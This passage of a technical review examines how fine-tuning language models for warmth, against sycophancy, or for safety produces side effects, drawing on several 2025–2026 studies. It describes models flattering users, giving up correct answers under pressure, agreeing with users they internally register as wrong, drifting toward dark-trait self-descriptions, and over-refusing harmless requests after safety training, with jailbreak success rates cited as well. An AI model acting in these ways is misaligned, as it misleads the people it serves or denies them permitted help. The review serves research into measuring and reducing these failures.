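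Cost is not a major obstacle to testing more teachers, students and judges. The ten adapters on Qwen3.5-4B cost about $8 in total, including the preference pairs but not the introspection stage, which would have added about $15 per trait. At that price, training three students of similar size with each of two teachers would require six sets of adapters and cost about $50. A second judge could score the same answers, and a control adapter for each teacher and student would show how much of the change came from the recipe.

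## Training for warmth or against flattery, with matched controls

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used several controls to separate the effect of warmth on accuracy from that of fine-tuning itself. Their results, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that friendlier models can make more factual errors and agree more often with mistaken users. Other researchers have trained models against sycophancy and found that this can have side effects too.

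### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to sound like a close, supportive friend and told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They used an even mix of factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and everything else, to keep the models from linking warmth to one kind of task or learning not to refuse.

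They then used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B with rank-8 adapters. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which updates all the weights. To measure warmth, they compared the probability that GPT-2, a small model, assigned to each answer after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the main tests use the models from the end of the second pass.

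The tests consisted of 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about the user's family), plus 125 on conspiracy theories. The models wrote free-text answers, and GPT-4o marked them against reference answers. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with the other 86% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 96% of the time.

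Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user admired the model.

When users stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so only about 3.4 points can be attributed to sycophancy. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points fits only the worst-affected models and kinds of message.

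The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives results for each model. The table shows the rise in errors in percentage points and, in the last column, the change in MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user, false belief | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 | −8.6 |
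| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 | −2.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as systematic rather than specific to one model. The direction of the effect in the table supports this, although Llama 8B's accuracy hardly changed on plain questions. Sadness had a less general effect. It widened the gap in both Llama models and in Qwen, but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o when the user stated no belief.

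Changes in MMLU scores predicted these losses poorly. Mistral Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after training, yet it lost the most accuracy on plain questions. Llama 8B lost the most on MMLU and the least on plain questions.

### What each control rules out

MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K tested whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. No model's GSM8K score fell by more than 2.7 points, and only Llama 8B lost much on MMLU. A general loss of knowledge or reasoning is therefore unlikely to have caused the extra errors in the other four models.

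Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which might make it more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the safeguards had weakened by giving the models a set of harmful requests. Each model's refusal rate stayed within about two percentage points of its level before fine-tuning.

Ordinary refusals changed, however, and the scores leave them out except on the conspiracy questions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before training and 50 after. The warm model's score therefore includes several hundred answers to questions the original declined. If all of them were wrong, they would add about four points to its medical error rate. Fewer refusals can't explain the overall result, because warm Qwen and warm Mistral Small declined more medical prompts than their originals did.

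The warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and a shorter answer has less room for the correct fact. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found that the error rate rose by 7.0 points.

The most important control was training on the same conversations with answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', depending on the model and the kind of message. The choice of conversations therefore can't explain the damage on its own, and for the two open models, neither can the training settings. The GPT-4o comparison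 is less exact because its cold version needed a lower learning rate. Llama 8B and Mistral Small had no cold versions, so this control is missing for the model with the largest loss on plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) instead of training for it. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. In the preprint, the warm prompt raised Qwen's errors by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. It lowered Llama 70B's errors by 4.4 points on plain questions but raised them by 3.7 points when a sad user stated a false belief. Warmth can evidently harm accuracy without fine-tuning, though in Llama 70B it did so only in some situations.

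### Did the rewriting soften the content?

The experiment depends on GPT-4o having changed only the tone of the answers. If it turned a warning into a reassurance or dropped an awkward fact, the models would have learned worse content as well as a warmer style. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals. Even if all 50 were sound, up to about 6% of the answers, or some 220 of the 3,667, could plausibly be faulty.

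Ibrahim and colleagues describe the cold control's answers as a second rewrite, which stripped the warmth from the warm dataset. If so, any fact lost in the warm rewrite was also missing from the cold answers, yet the cold models stayed accurate, so missing facts are an unlikely cause of the warm models' lower accuracy. But the second rewrite also removed reassurance and validation, so the control can't show whether these had softened the message in the warm answers. Qwen became less accurate with only a system prompt and no rewritten answers, which gives some evidence on this point.

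This definition of warmth is close to agreement, which is part of the difficulty. The rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on such answers might also validate the user's beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so training a model on one habit strengthens the other. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect, and they propose trying examples of warm but honest disagreement.

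The main objection is that much of the lost accuracy comes from distribution shift, which here means training a model on conversations unlike the text it would normally see or write, and not from the warm rewriting. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) bases this conclusion on models trained on ShareGPT, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, and on controls trained on the same data.

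This seems to contradict the cold control, but the two results can both be right. Let $s$ be the effect on accuracy of training on these conversations at all, $w$ the effect of making the answers warm, and $c$ the effect of making them cold:

$$\text{warm change} = s + w, \qquad \text{cold change} = s + c$$

On plain questions, Llama 70B lost 4.8 points after warm training and gained 7.1 after cold training. The difference is $w - c = -11.9$, but these results don't determine $s$, the effect of training on the unaltered answers. If that training alone would have lowered Llama's score by 4.8 points, the warm rewriting did no harm and the cold rewriting added 11.9 points. If it would have had no effect, the warm rewriting caused the 4.8-point loss. The cold rewriting probably did have an effect of its own, because the training is unlikely to have taught Llama many new facts. Testing a model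 trained on the unaltered answers would give $s$ directly.

For Qwen, the same subtraction gives −8.5, and its cold version was only 1.2 points less accurate than the original. The simplest explanation is that warmth, rather than the conversations themselves, caused most of the accuracy loss. Distribution shift could be the main cause only if the cold style had offset it almost exactly. The objection is therefore stronger for Llama 70B than for Qwen.

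Character training gives the objection some further support, since Maiya and colleagues' candid persona lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score about as much as their gentle one. However, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* also reports that reinforcement learning for empathy made models more empathetic but weakened their factual recall and honesty about beliefs. It concludes that the effects of warmth vary by task, model and training method. It also found that adapting the tone to the task did more to improve honesty and reduce sycophancy than general warmth training did, but raised empathy less consistently.

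### Training against sycophancy can suppress valid corrections

Training can unintentionally make a model sycophantic, for instance when the model learns from a teacher's answers or a group's opinions. Removing sycophancy is hard because a model that never changes its answer is no better than one that always gives in. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two kinds of change separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of initially correct answers that a model gives up when the user merely says "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X is wrong. *Rational updating* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when given a note with relevant evidence.

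They tested four models on four sets of questions: TruthfulQA, PopQA (facts about lesser-known people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics). The table below shows the averages before training. The last column shows the results when the same evidence is presented as the user's own opinion.

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a note | Updates on the user's word |
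|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up correct answers when pressured without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. Qwen3 yielded to such pressure far less. Every model updated less readily when the evidence came in the user's voice than when it was presented another way.

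Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train rank-16 adapters on pairs built from each model's own behaviour. They trained some adapters only on pressure pairs, in which the chosen answer does not yield. They trained others on both pressure pairs and evidence pairs, in which the chosen answer accepts the correction. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on held-out questions, in percentage points. A good result is less yielding and more updating on a note.

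| Questions | Yielding, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training on pressure pairs alone lowered the rate at which Llama updated wrong answers when shown evidence by 53.7 points. That rate had been about 80% on the calibration questions, so a fall of this size would leave Llama correcting only about a quarter of its mistakes. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and updating on evidence.

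In both Llama models and in Gemma, training on pressure pairs reduced yielding on all four sets of questions, but in each of these models at least one measure of updating got worse on three of the four sets. In Qwen3, however, yielding rose on every set, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Qwen3 had little sycophancy to begin with, and the training seems to have disturbed behaviour that was already good.

The count of trade-offs somewhat overstates the problem because it includes any worsening, however small. On TruthfulQA, which has only about 120 test questions, Llama 3.1's trade-off was a 3-point fall in updating on the user's word, or about two answers. The losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are too large to dismiss this way.

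It is also unclear how rational the original updating was. EX-FEVER allows only two answers, so a model that switches whenever anyone replies would score 100% on both yielding and updating. Llama 3.1 started close to that, at 91% and 80% respectively, so some of the updating that training removed may have been the same habit of switching. Testing with misleading or irrelevant notes would reveal this, but Ma and colleagues used only evidence that supports the correct answer.

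Adding evidence pairs helped a good deal. On EX-FEVER, it removed the loss of updating in Llama 3.1 and kept most of the gain in resistance. Ma and colleagues still count trade-offs in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set after joint training, three of them in Qwen3. The joint runs for Llama 3.1 also used 1,211 pairs, compared with 336 for pressure alone, so part of the improvement may come from more data. Even so, developers who want a model to resist pressure should include examples in which the user is right.

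Ma and colleagues think the trade-off persists because both behaviours use the same parts of the model. They ranked MLP neurons by their influence on each behaviour and compared the top 50 for yielding to pressure with the top 50 for updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two lists shared between 32 and 45 neurons, when chance would give almost none. They also measured the average shift in internal activations caused by pressure and the average shift caused by evidence. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was positive in all 16 combinations of model and questions, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84.

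These numbers may overstate what yielding and updating have in common, because both comparisons use a conversation with no second message as the baseline. Any follow-up from the user, even "thanks", would shift the activations. Suppose that pressure causes a shift $f + p$ and evidence a shift $f + e$, where $f$ is the effect of receiving any reply at all and the three parts are at right angles to each other. If $p$ and $e$ have the same length, the cosine is

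$$\cos = \frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2 + |p|^2}$$

With $|f|^2$ at 1.5 times $|p|^2$, this gives 0.6, a typical value in the study, even though pressure and evidence have nothing specific in common. Using a neutral follow-up message as the baseline would remove $f$. Ma and colleagues removed each direction's overlap with the other before using the directions to steer the models on TruthfulQA. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, so the two behaviours seem at least partly separable.

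### DPO against sycophancy beside a sham run

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied what happens inside a model when training makes it less sycophantic. Pandey trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 preference pairs. In each prompt, a user answered a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" The chosen reply disagreed in the half of the prompts where the user was wrong and agreed in the half where the user was right, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing.

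Pandey also trained a sham version of each model on the same prompts, randomly swapping which reply in each pair counted as chosen. The sham models had the same kind of adapter and received the same number of updates, but the labels had no consistent pattern to learn.

Mistral's rate of agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2%, and Gemma's fell from 52% to 28%. If these rates come from the 50 held-out questions, the falls are about 3.9 and 2.5 standard errors, so both are probably real. But the test prompts had the same wording as the training prompts. Pandey also gives no sycophancy rate for the sham models, so they can't be used to work out how much of the behavioural change came from the preferences themselves.

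The adapters changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. This was apparently enough to change sycophancy, at least for one form of question, despite Sadasivan's failures with attention-only adapters.

Pandey used the sham runs to interpret what the models still represented internally. Pandey trained a linear probe to detect from the activations whether the user's stated opinion was wrong, then tested it on plain true and false statements. If the probe still works there, the model represents "this is wrong" similarly in both situations. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance.

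| Model | Before training | Anti-sycophancy DPO | Sham DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The scores hardly moved, although Mistral had almost stopped agreeing with wrong opinions. Training seems to have left the signal in place and changed how the model uses it. The evidence is stronger for Mistral, because Gemma's score was modest to begin with. Both changes are smaller than the 0.05 margin that Pandey had set in advance for calling the scores equivalent. But with 200 test statements, each score is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that the true change is within the margin.

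A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Pandey addressed this by switching off 13 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that were important both for judging statements and for responding to users' opinions. Agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. In Gemma, at least, these heads affect whether the model defers to the user and are not needed for telling true statements from false ones. (Gemma started from 52% in the DPO experiment, so the rates vary considerably between samples of questions.)

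The two sets of heads overlapped in all 12 models that Pandey examined, which come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with between 40% and 87% of the most important heads shared by both tasks. Meta's later training gave a similar result to the DPO experiment on a larger scale. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. That comparison has no sham control, because Meta changed the post-training as a whole.

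Pandey's probe could also help to explain the warmth results. If it worked as well on a warm model as on the original, the warm model would probably still be detecting the user's mistake but agreeing anyway. A much lower score would suggest that the training had damaged the model's ability to tell true from false.

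## Supervised fine-tuning and DPO compared on the same data

Ibrahim and colleagues used SFT to make models warmer, while Pandey and Ma and colleagues used DPO to make them less sycophantic. We can't tell from their results which method has fewer side effects, because the training data also differed. A fair comparison requires training the same models on the same examples with each method, then measuring both the intended change and the side effects. Zhao and colleagues did this with opinions from 13 demographic groups.

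Earlier comparisons focused on which method performed better. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports more than 300 adapter runs on LLaMA-1, its chat version Vicuna, and the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. DPO worked better on the instruction-tuned models and SFT worked better on the pretrained ones, but the two methods used different ranks and learning rates. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO added little to strong SFT in a model the size of GPT-2. All four models in the group-alignment study were instruction-tuned, so based on the 2024 results, we would expect DPO to do well.

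### Learning a group's opinions

Zhao and colleagues started from 1,330 usable survey questions and kept 265 for testing. The 13 groups divide Americans by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group and model, the researchers trained one rank-16 adapter with SFT and one with DPO, for 104 in total. Each adapter's data contained between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs of replies. DPO used both replies in a pair, and SFT used only the chosen one.

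Each survey option in a test question had ready-made replies, and the option whose replies the trained model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The table shows how often this matched the group's most common answer, averaged over the 13 groups.

| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | Groups where DPO gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37.5% | 43.0% | 45.0% | 11, with one tie |
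| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 44.1% | 47.4% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 44.9% | 48.0% | 11 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 41.4% | 46.6% | 47.8% | 8, with one tie |

DPO gained more than SFT in 83% of the 52 comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Its advantage was clear in Qwen and Llama but small in OLMo, where SFT did better for four of the 13 groups.

A model could improve its score by learning which answers are popular with everyone. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions on which two groups disagree, such as one where most Democrats chose one answer and most Republicans another. They compared how often the Democrat-trained and Republican-trained models picked the Democrats' answer, and did the same for every other pair of groups.

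| Method | Model trained on that group | Model trained on another group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0 |
| One-line persona prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.021 |
| SFT | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.074 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 | 0.127 |

SFT also slightly raised the rate for the other group's models, so a small part of its gain was general. DPO lowered that rate, probably because the rejected replies often argued for the other group's answer. The DPO gap was widest for politics, at 0.268, and narrowest for marital status, at 0.072.

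The scoring method may favour DPO. DPO trains a model to make one reply more probable than another, and the test compares the probabilities of replies by the same writer, GPT-OSS-120B. The trained models wrote no answers for this test, so it doesn't show which method would better convey a group's opinions in conversation.

### Why SFT made every model more direct

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on tasks unrelated to the surveys. One task used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 200. DeepSeek V3.2 rated the models' replies from 1 to 5 on three measures of social sycophancy: how warmly they validated the poster, how indirectly they gave their assessment, and how fully they accepted the poster's framing.

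The other four measures came from factual questions. Two measured how accuracy changed when the user stated a belief, one across all beliefs and the other across misleading ones only. The last two were the share of questions on which the model dropped a correct answer after the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the net loss of accuracy after that reply.

SFT lowered indirectness for all 52 combinations of model and group, by more than a point on average. It also lowered validation in 81% of them and raised acceptance of the author's framing in nearly all. DPO scores stayed close to the original model's on all three measures. The table gives the final scores for indirectness and two of the factual measures, averaged over groups. Both methods start from the same model, so the difference between their final scores equals the difference between their shifts.

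| Model | Indirectness, SFT | Indirectness, DPO | Accuracy lost to misleading beliefs, SFT | Same, DPO | Correct answers dropped, SFT | Same, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.12 | 3.56 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.92 | 3.62 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67 | 2.80 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.01 | 3.33 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 15.8% | 7.3% |

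The difference in indirectness is large and consistent, while the factual differences depend on the model family. OLMo was much less sycophantic after DPO than after SFT, but Llama was slightly more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPO shifts models less in harmful directions. That holds overall, but a developer using Llama could not rely on it.

The training replies offer a simple explanation for the directness. Because Zhao and colleagues had filtered out replies that hedged, every reply was direct, whether it was chosen or rejected. SFT raises the probability of everything in the chosen replies, including their directness. In DPO, what the two replies share tends to cancel. Suppose that a reply's log-ratio is the sum of a part $s$ for its direct style and a part $o$ for its opinion. The margin is then

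$$\beta\big[(s+o_w)-(s+o_l)\big] = \beta\,(o_w-o_l)$$

so becoming more direct does nothing to reduce the loss. Real replies don't divide this neatly, but the calculation shows why DPO had little reason to change the models' directness. It also suggests how to build pairs for a trait that consists partly of style. If the developer who wants a cautious model uses pairs in which both answers hedge equally, DPO will teach it little about hedging.

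This protection disappears when the two answers in a pair come from different models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B less than half as much as DPO did. The side effects of DPO therefore depend on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones, and are not always milder than those of SFT.

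The group-alignment comparison also controls for the data better than for the training settings. SFT's learning rate was twice DPO's, which could explain some of SFT's larger shifts but is less likely to explain why nearly all the shifts went in one direction.

### Which shifts followed the training data

If side effects come from the opinions in the training data, they should differ between groups. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the DPO adapters. For each measure, they removed the average shift for each demographic division, then calculated how much of the remaining variation was explained by group. They compared this with the results from 5,000 random shuffles of the group labels.

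| Measure | Explained by group | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 43.9% | 18.1% |
| Net accuracy lost when challenged | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 27.4% | 12.8% |
| Sensitivity to any stated belief | 25.3% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy lost to misleading beliefs | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| Indirectness | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Acceptance of the author's framing | 2.5% | 6.7% |

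The first three measures followed the training data more than chance would explain. The other four did not, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these varied with the base model. However, the test can detect only influences that differ between groups. GPT-OSS wrote all 13 datasets in the same direct style, so the test would miss any effect of that style. The fall in indirectness under SFT almost certainly came from the data, even though it occurred for every group.

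In all four models, DPO improved the opinion match more for Democrats than for Republicans, by 6.1 percentage points on average, and more for women than for men, by 6.3 points. In three of the four, the match improved more for people who had never married than for married people. The differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

As a side effect, DPO on Republican opinions made all four models less validating, while DPO on Democratic opinions made three of them more validating. Every Democrat-trained model also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged than the original model did. But the validation result depends on the training method. After SFT, the Republican version of Qwen 2.5 3B was more validating than the Democratic version, at 2.92 against 2.48, while the other three models kept the same order as under DPO.

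The Reddit posts show how survey opinions might carry over to personal advice. One poster had left work for five hours while their 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital. A supervisor accused the poster of taking advantage, and the poster then cut their own lunch break from 90 minutes to 30. The Democrat-trained OLMo told the poster "You are *not* the bad guy" and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems. The Republican-trained version pointed to workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the chosen replies for the two groups were opposite.

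If that question influenced the reply, the model may have learned a view about work rather than a tendency to flatter. Zhao and colleagues accept this reading, and note that finding a similar training question doesn't prove that it caused the reply. The cosine similarity here was modest, at about 0.4. The example still matters because training an assistant on political or social views may also change its advice on unrelated personal problems.

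Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter once, all with the same random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Agreement between models partly makes up for this, though the four models come from only three families. All four have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the surveys and posts reflect American society. As a matched control, Zhao and colleagues suggest training on groups of randomly selected respondents, because any shifts that also occurred with those groups could not come from demographic differences.

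### How opposite shifts cancel in an average

Researchers often combine several sycophancy measures into one score, which can hide most of what training changed. Suppose an adapter raises validation by 1.2 standard deviations and sensitivity to the user's beliefs by 0.4, but lowers acceptance of the user's framing by 0.8 and the share of correct answers dropped by 0.6. The average shift is

$$\frac{1.2+0.4-0.8-0.6}{4}=0.05$$

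which looks like no change. Ignoring the signs gives the average size of the shifts:

$$\frac{1.2+0.4+0.8+0.6}{4}=0.75$$

In the group-alignment study, the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was about twice the size of the signed average. For 9 of the 52 DPO adapters, the signed average was below a quarter of a standard deviation even though at least one measure had moved by more than one standard deviation.

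Which method looks better depends on how the changes are averaged. SFT scores better on the social measures when the average keeps the sign of each change, because a large fall in validation or indirectness then counts as an improvement. DPO scores better when the average uses only the size of each change. Zhao and colleagues describe these shifts as displacement rather than harm, which seems right, since a more direct answer isn't necessarily better or worse.

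Opposite changes can also partly cancel out within a single measure. After DPO, OLMo's accuracy rose by a net 11.9 points when the user asked "Are you sure?". The model dropped a correct answer on 7.3% of the questions, so it must have corrected a wrong one on about 19.2%. A developer who wants a model that keeps its correct answers needs to know how often it drops them, as well as the net gain.

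### What DPO's reference model might do

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO may cause smaller shifts because it uses a reference model, which SFT lacks. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes the reference model as keeping the trained model from deviating too far. But DPO compares the two models only on the training pairs, so the loss doesn't directly penalise changes in how the model answers other prompts, such as Reddit posts.

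The gradient makes its role clearer. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla\Delta_\theta$$

The reference model appears only in the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$, so it affects how much each pair contributes to the update but not the direction of that contribution.

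Suppose the original model favours the rejected reply in a pair by 20 units of log-probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the reference, the pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time the model rates both replies equally. Without it, the weight would start at 0.88 and still be 0.5 at that point, so the pair would continue to drive much stronger updates. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this behaviour in methods without a reference, and reports that they are markedly less robust because they don't keep the model close to the reference.

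The effect reverses for a pair that the model already ranks correctly. If the model initially scores the chosen reply 20 units higher, the weight starts at 0.5 with a reference and 0.12 without one. A reference model therefore limits training on some pairs and prolongs it on others, and its effect on off-target shifts is hard to predict from the formula alone.

None of these studies isolates that effect. Zhao and colleagues say they did not test their explanation. Ma and colleagues trained an SFT control on DPO's chosen answers with identical optimisation and adapter settings, which avoids the difference in learning rates. But the control removes both the rejected answers and the reference model, so it can't separate their effects. *CapTrack* (2026) matches data size and training settings to compare how much models forget under instruction tuning and DPO. It says preference data have a protective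 effect because they implicitly preserve aspects of the reference model, but this too is an interpretation.

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint, in experiments that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises. Loosening it raised Mistral 7B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, from 12.36 to 16.25, but loosening it further lowered the score. They did not measure off-target shifts. A direct test would be to train on the group-alignment pairs with and without the reference, keeping everything else the same, and measure sycophancy again.

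### Longer training and persona drift

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It compares six training methods, including SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a frozen copy. It uses rank-16 adapters on two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The models were trained on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of ordinary tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity.

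The side effects measured were susceptibility to jailbreaks and agreement with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With up to 50,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks succeeded at similar rates under all the methods. With 400,000 tokens or more of mathematics training, Llama's agreement with the statements rose under both SFT and DPO, but not measurably under ORPO or the KL penalty. Patterns in the other datasets and models were broadly similar, with less drift after training on law.

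This seems to conflict with DPO's stability in the group-alignment study. Shorter training can't explain the difference, because even that study's smallest dataset contained about a million tokens of chosen replies, at around 80 tokens per reply. However, the studies measured different outcomes. Agreement with statements about personality is a form of self-description, and Han and colleagues found that self-descriptions can change without a matching change in behaviour.

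The results also provide little evidence about the effect of the reference model. ORPO has no reference model and did not drift, so a reference model can't be the only way to prevent drift. But the DPO formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues print omits the reference model. If they trained with that formula, their DPO runs did not test whether a reference model prevents drift. If they used the standard formula, the reference model failed to prevent it. They suggest that ORPO's additional SFT term prevents drift, but plain SFT drifted most of all, so that term can't be enough by itself. Another possible explanation is that ORPO uses unsafe answers as rejected examples, although DPO used them too.

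The findings on jailbreaks are less general than those on persona drift. On average across all amounts of training, jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 8.5% of the time after SFT on mathematics, 9.1% after DPO and 6.8% after ORPO. The rate was highest with the KL penalty, at 11.5%. On each of the other three datasets, the averages for all six methods were within 1.6 percentage points of one another, which is less than their margins of error. These figures don't support a firm ranking of the methods, though averaging over amounts of training may hide differences that appear only late in training.

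Inoculation prompting, one of the six methods, protected against jailbreaks but not against personality drift. It adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. After 800,000 tokens, Llama solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 60.0% after ORPO. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% after ORPO. Llama's personality scores drifted about as much as under SFT.

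### Safety training with adapters

DPO's smaller shifts can also mean that it changes the target behaviour less. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests using about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. SFT used the safe answers, and DPO used both. The table shows the results for adapters, mostly of rank 8. The first three columns of figures show how often attacks from a separate collection, WildJailbreak, produced an answer that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

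| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, SFT | Attacks, DPO | MMLU, before | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.1% | 7.8% | 29.4% | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 6.1% | 17.4% | 75.5 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 0.5% | 11.2% | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% | 7.2% | 40.0% | 56.8 | 53.4 | 55.1 |

Across all three model families, SFT prevented at least 79% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, while DPO prevented between 27% and 41%. DPO reduced MMLU accuracy less than SFT did in every model. Mou and colleagues also found that DPO changed the weights and internal activations less.

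By contrast, DPO had the stronger intended effect on opinions. This may be because refusals resemble one another, so a model can learn them as a uniform style, which SFT teaches well. Opinions change with each question, and a rejected reply shows the model exactly which alternative to avoid. The amount of training may also matter. Mou and colleagues ran SFT for three passes through the data and DPO for one when they updated all the weights, and they may have done the same with the adapters.

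A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Mou and colleagues noticed that models they had fully fine-tuned on safety data alone often refused harmless requests, but none of their tests measures such refusals in the adapted models. Scores for open-ended conversation fell by at most 0.35 on a ten-point scale after adapter training with SFT. This makes severe over-refusal unlikely, but the test has only 80 conversations and wasn't designed to provoke it.

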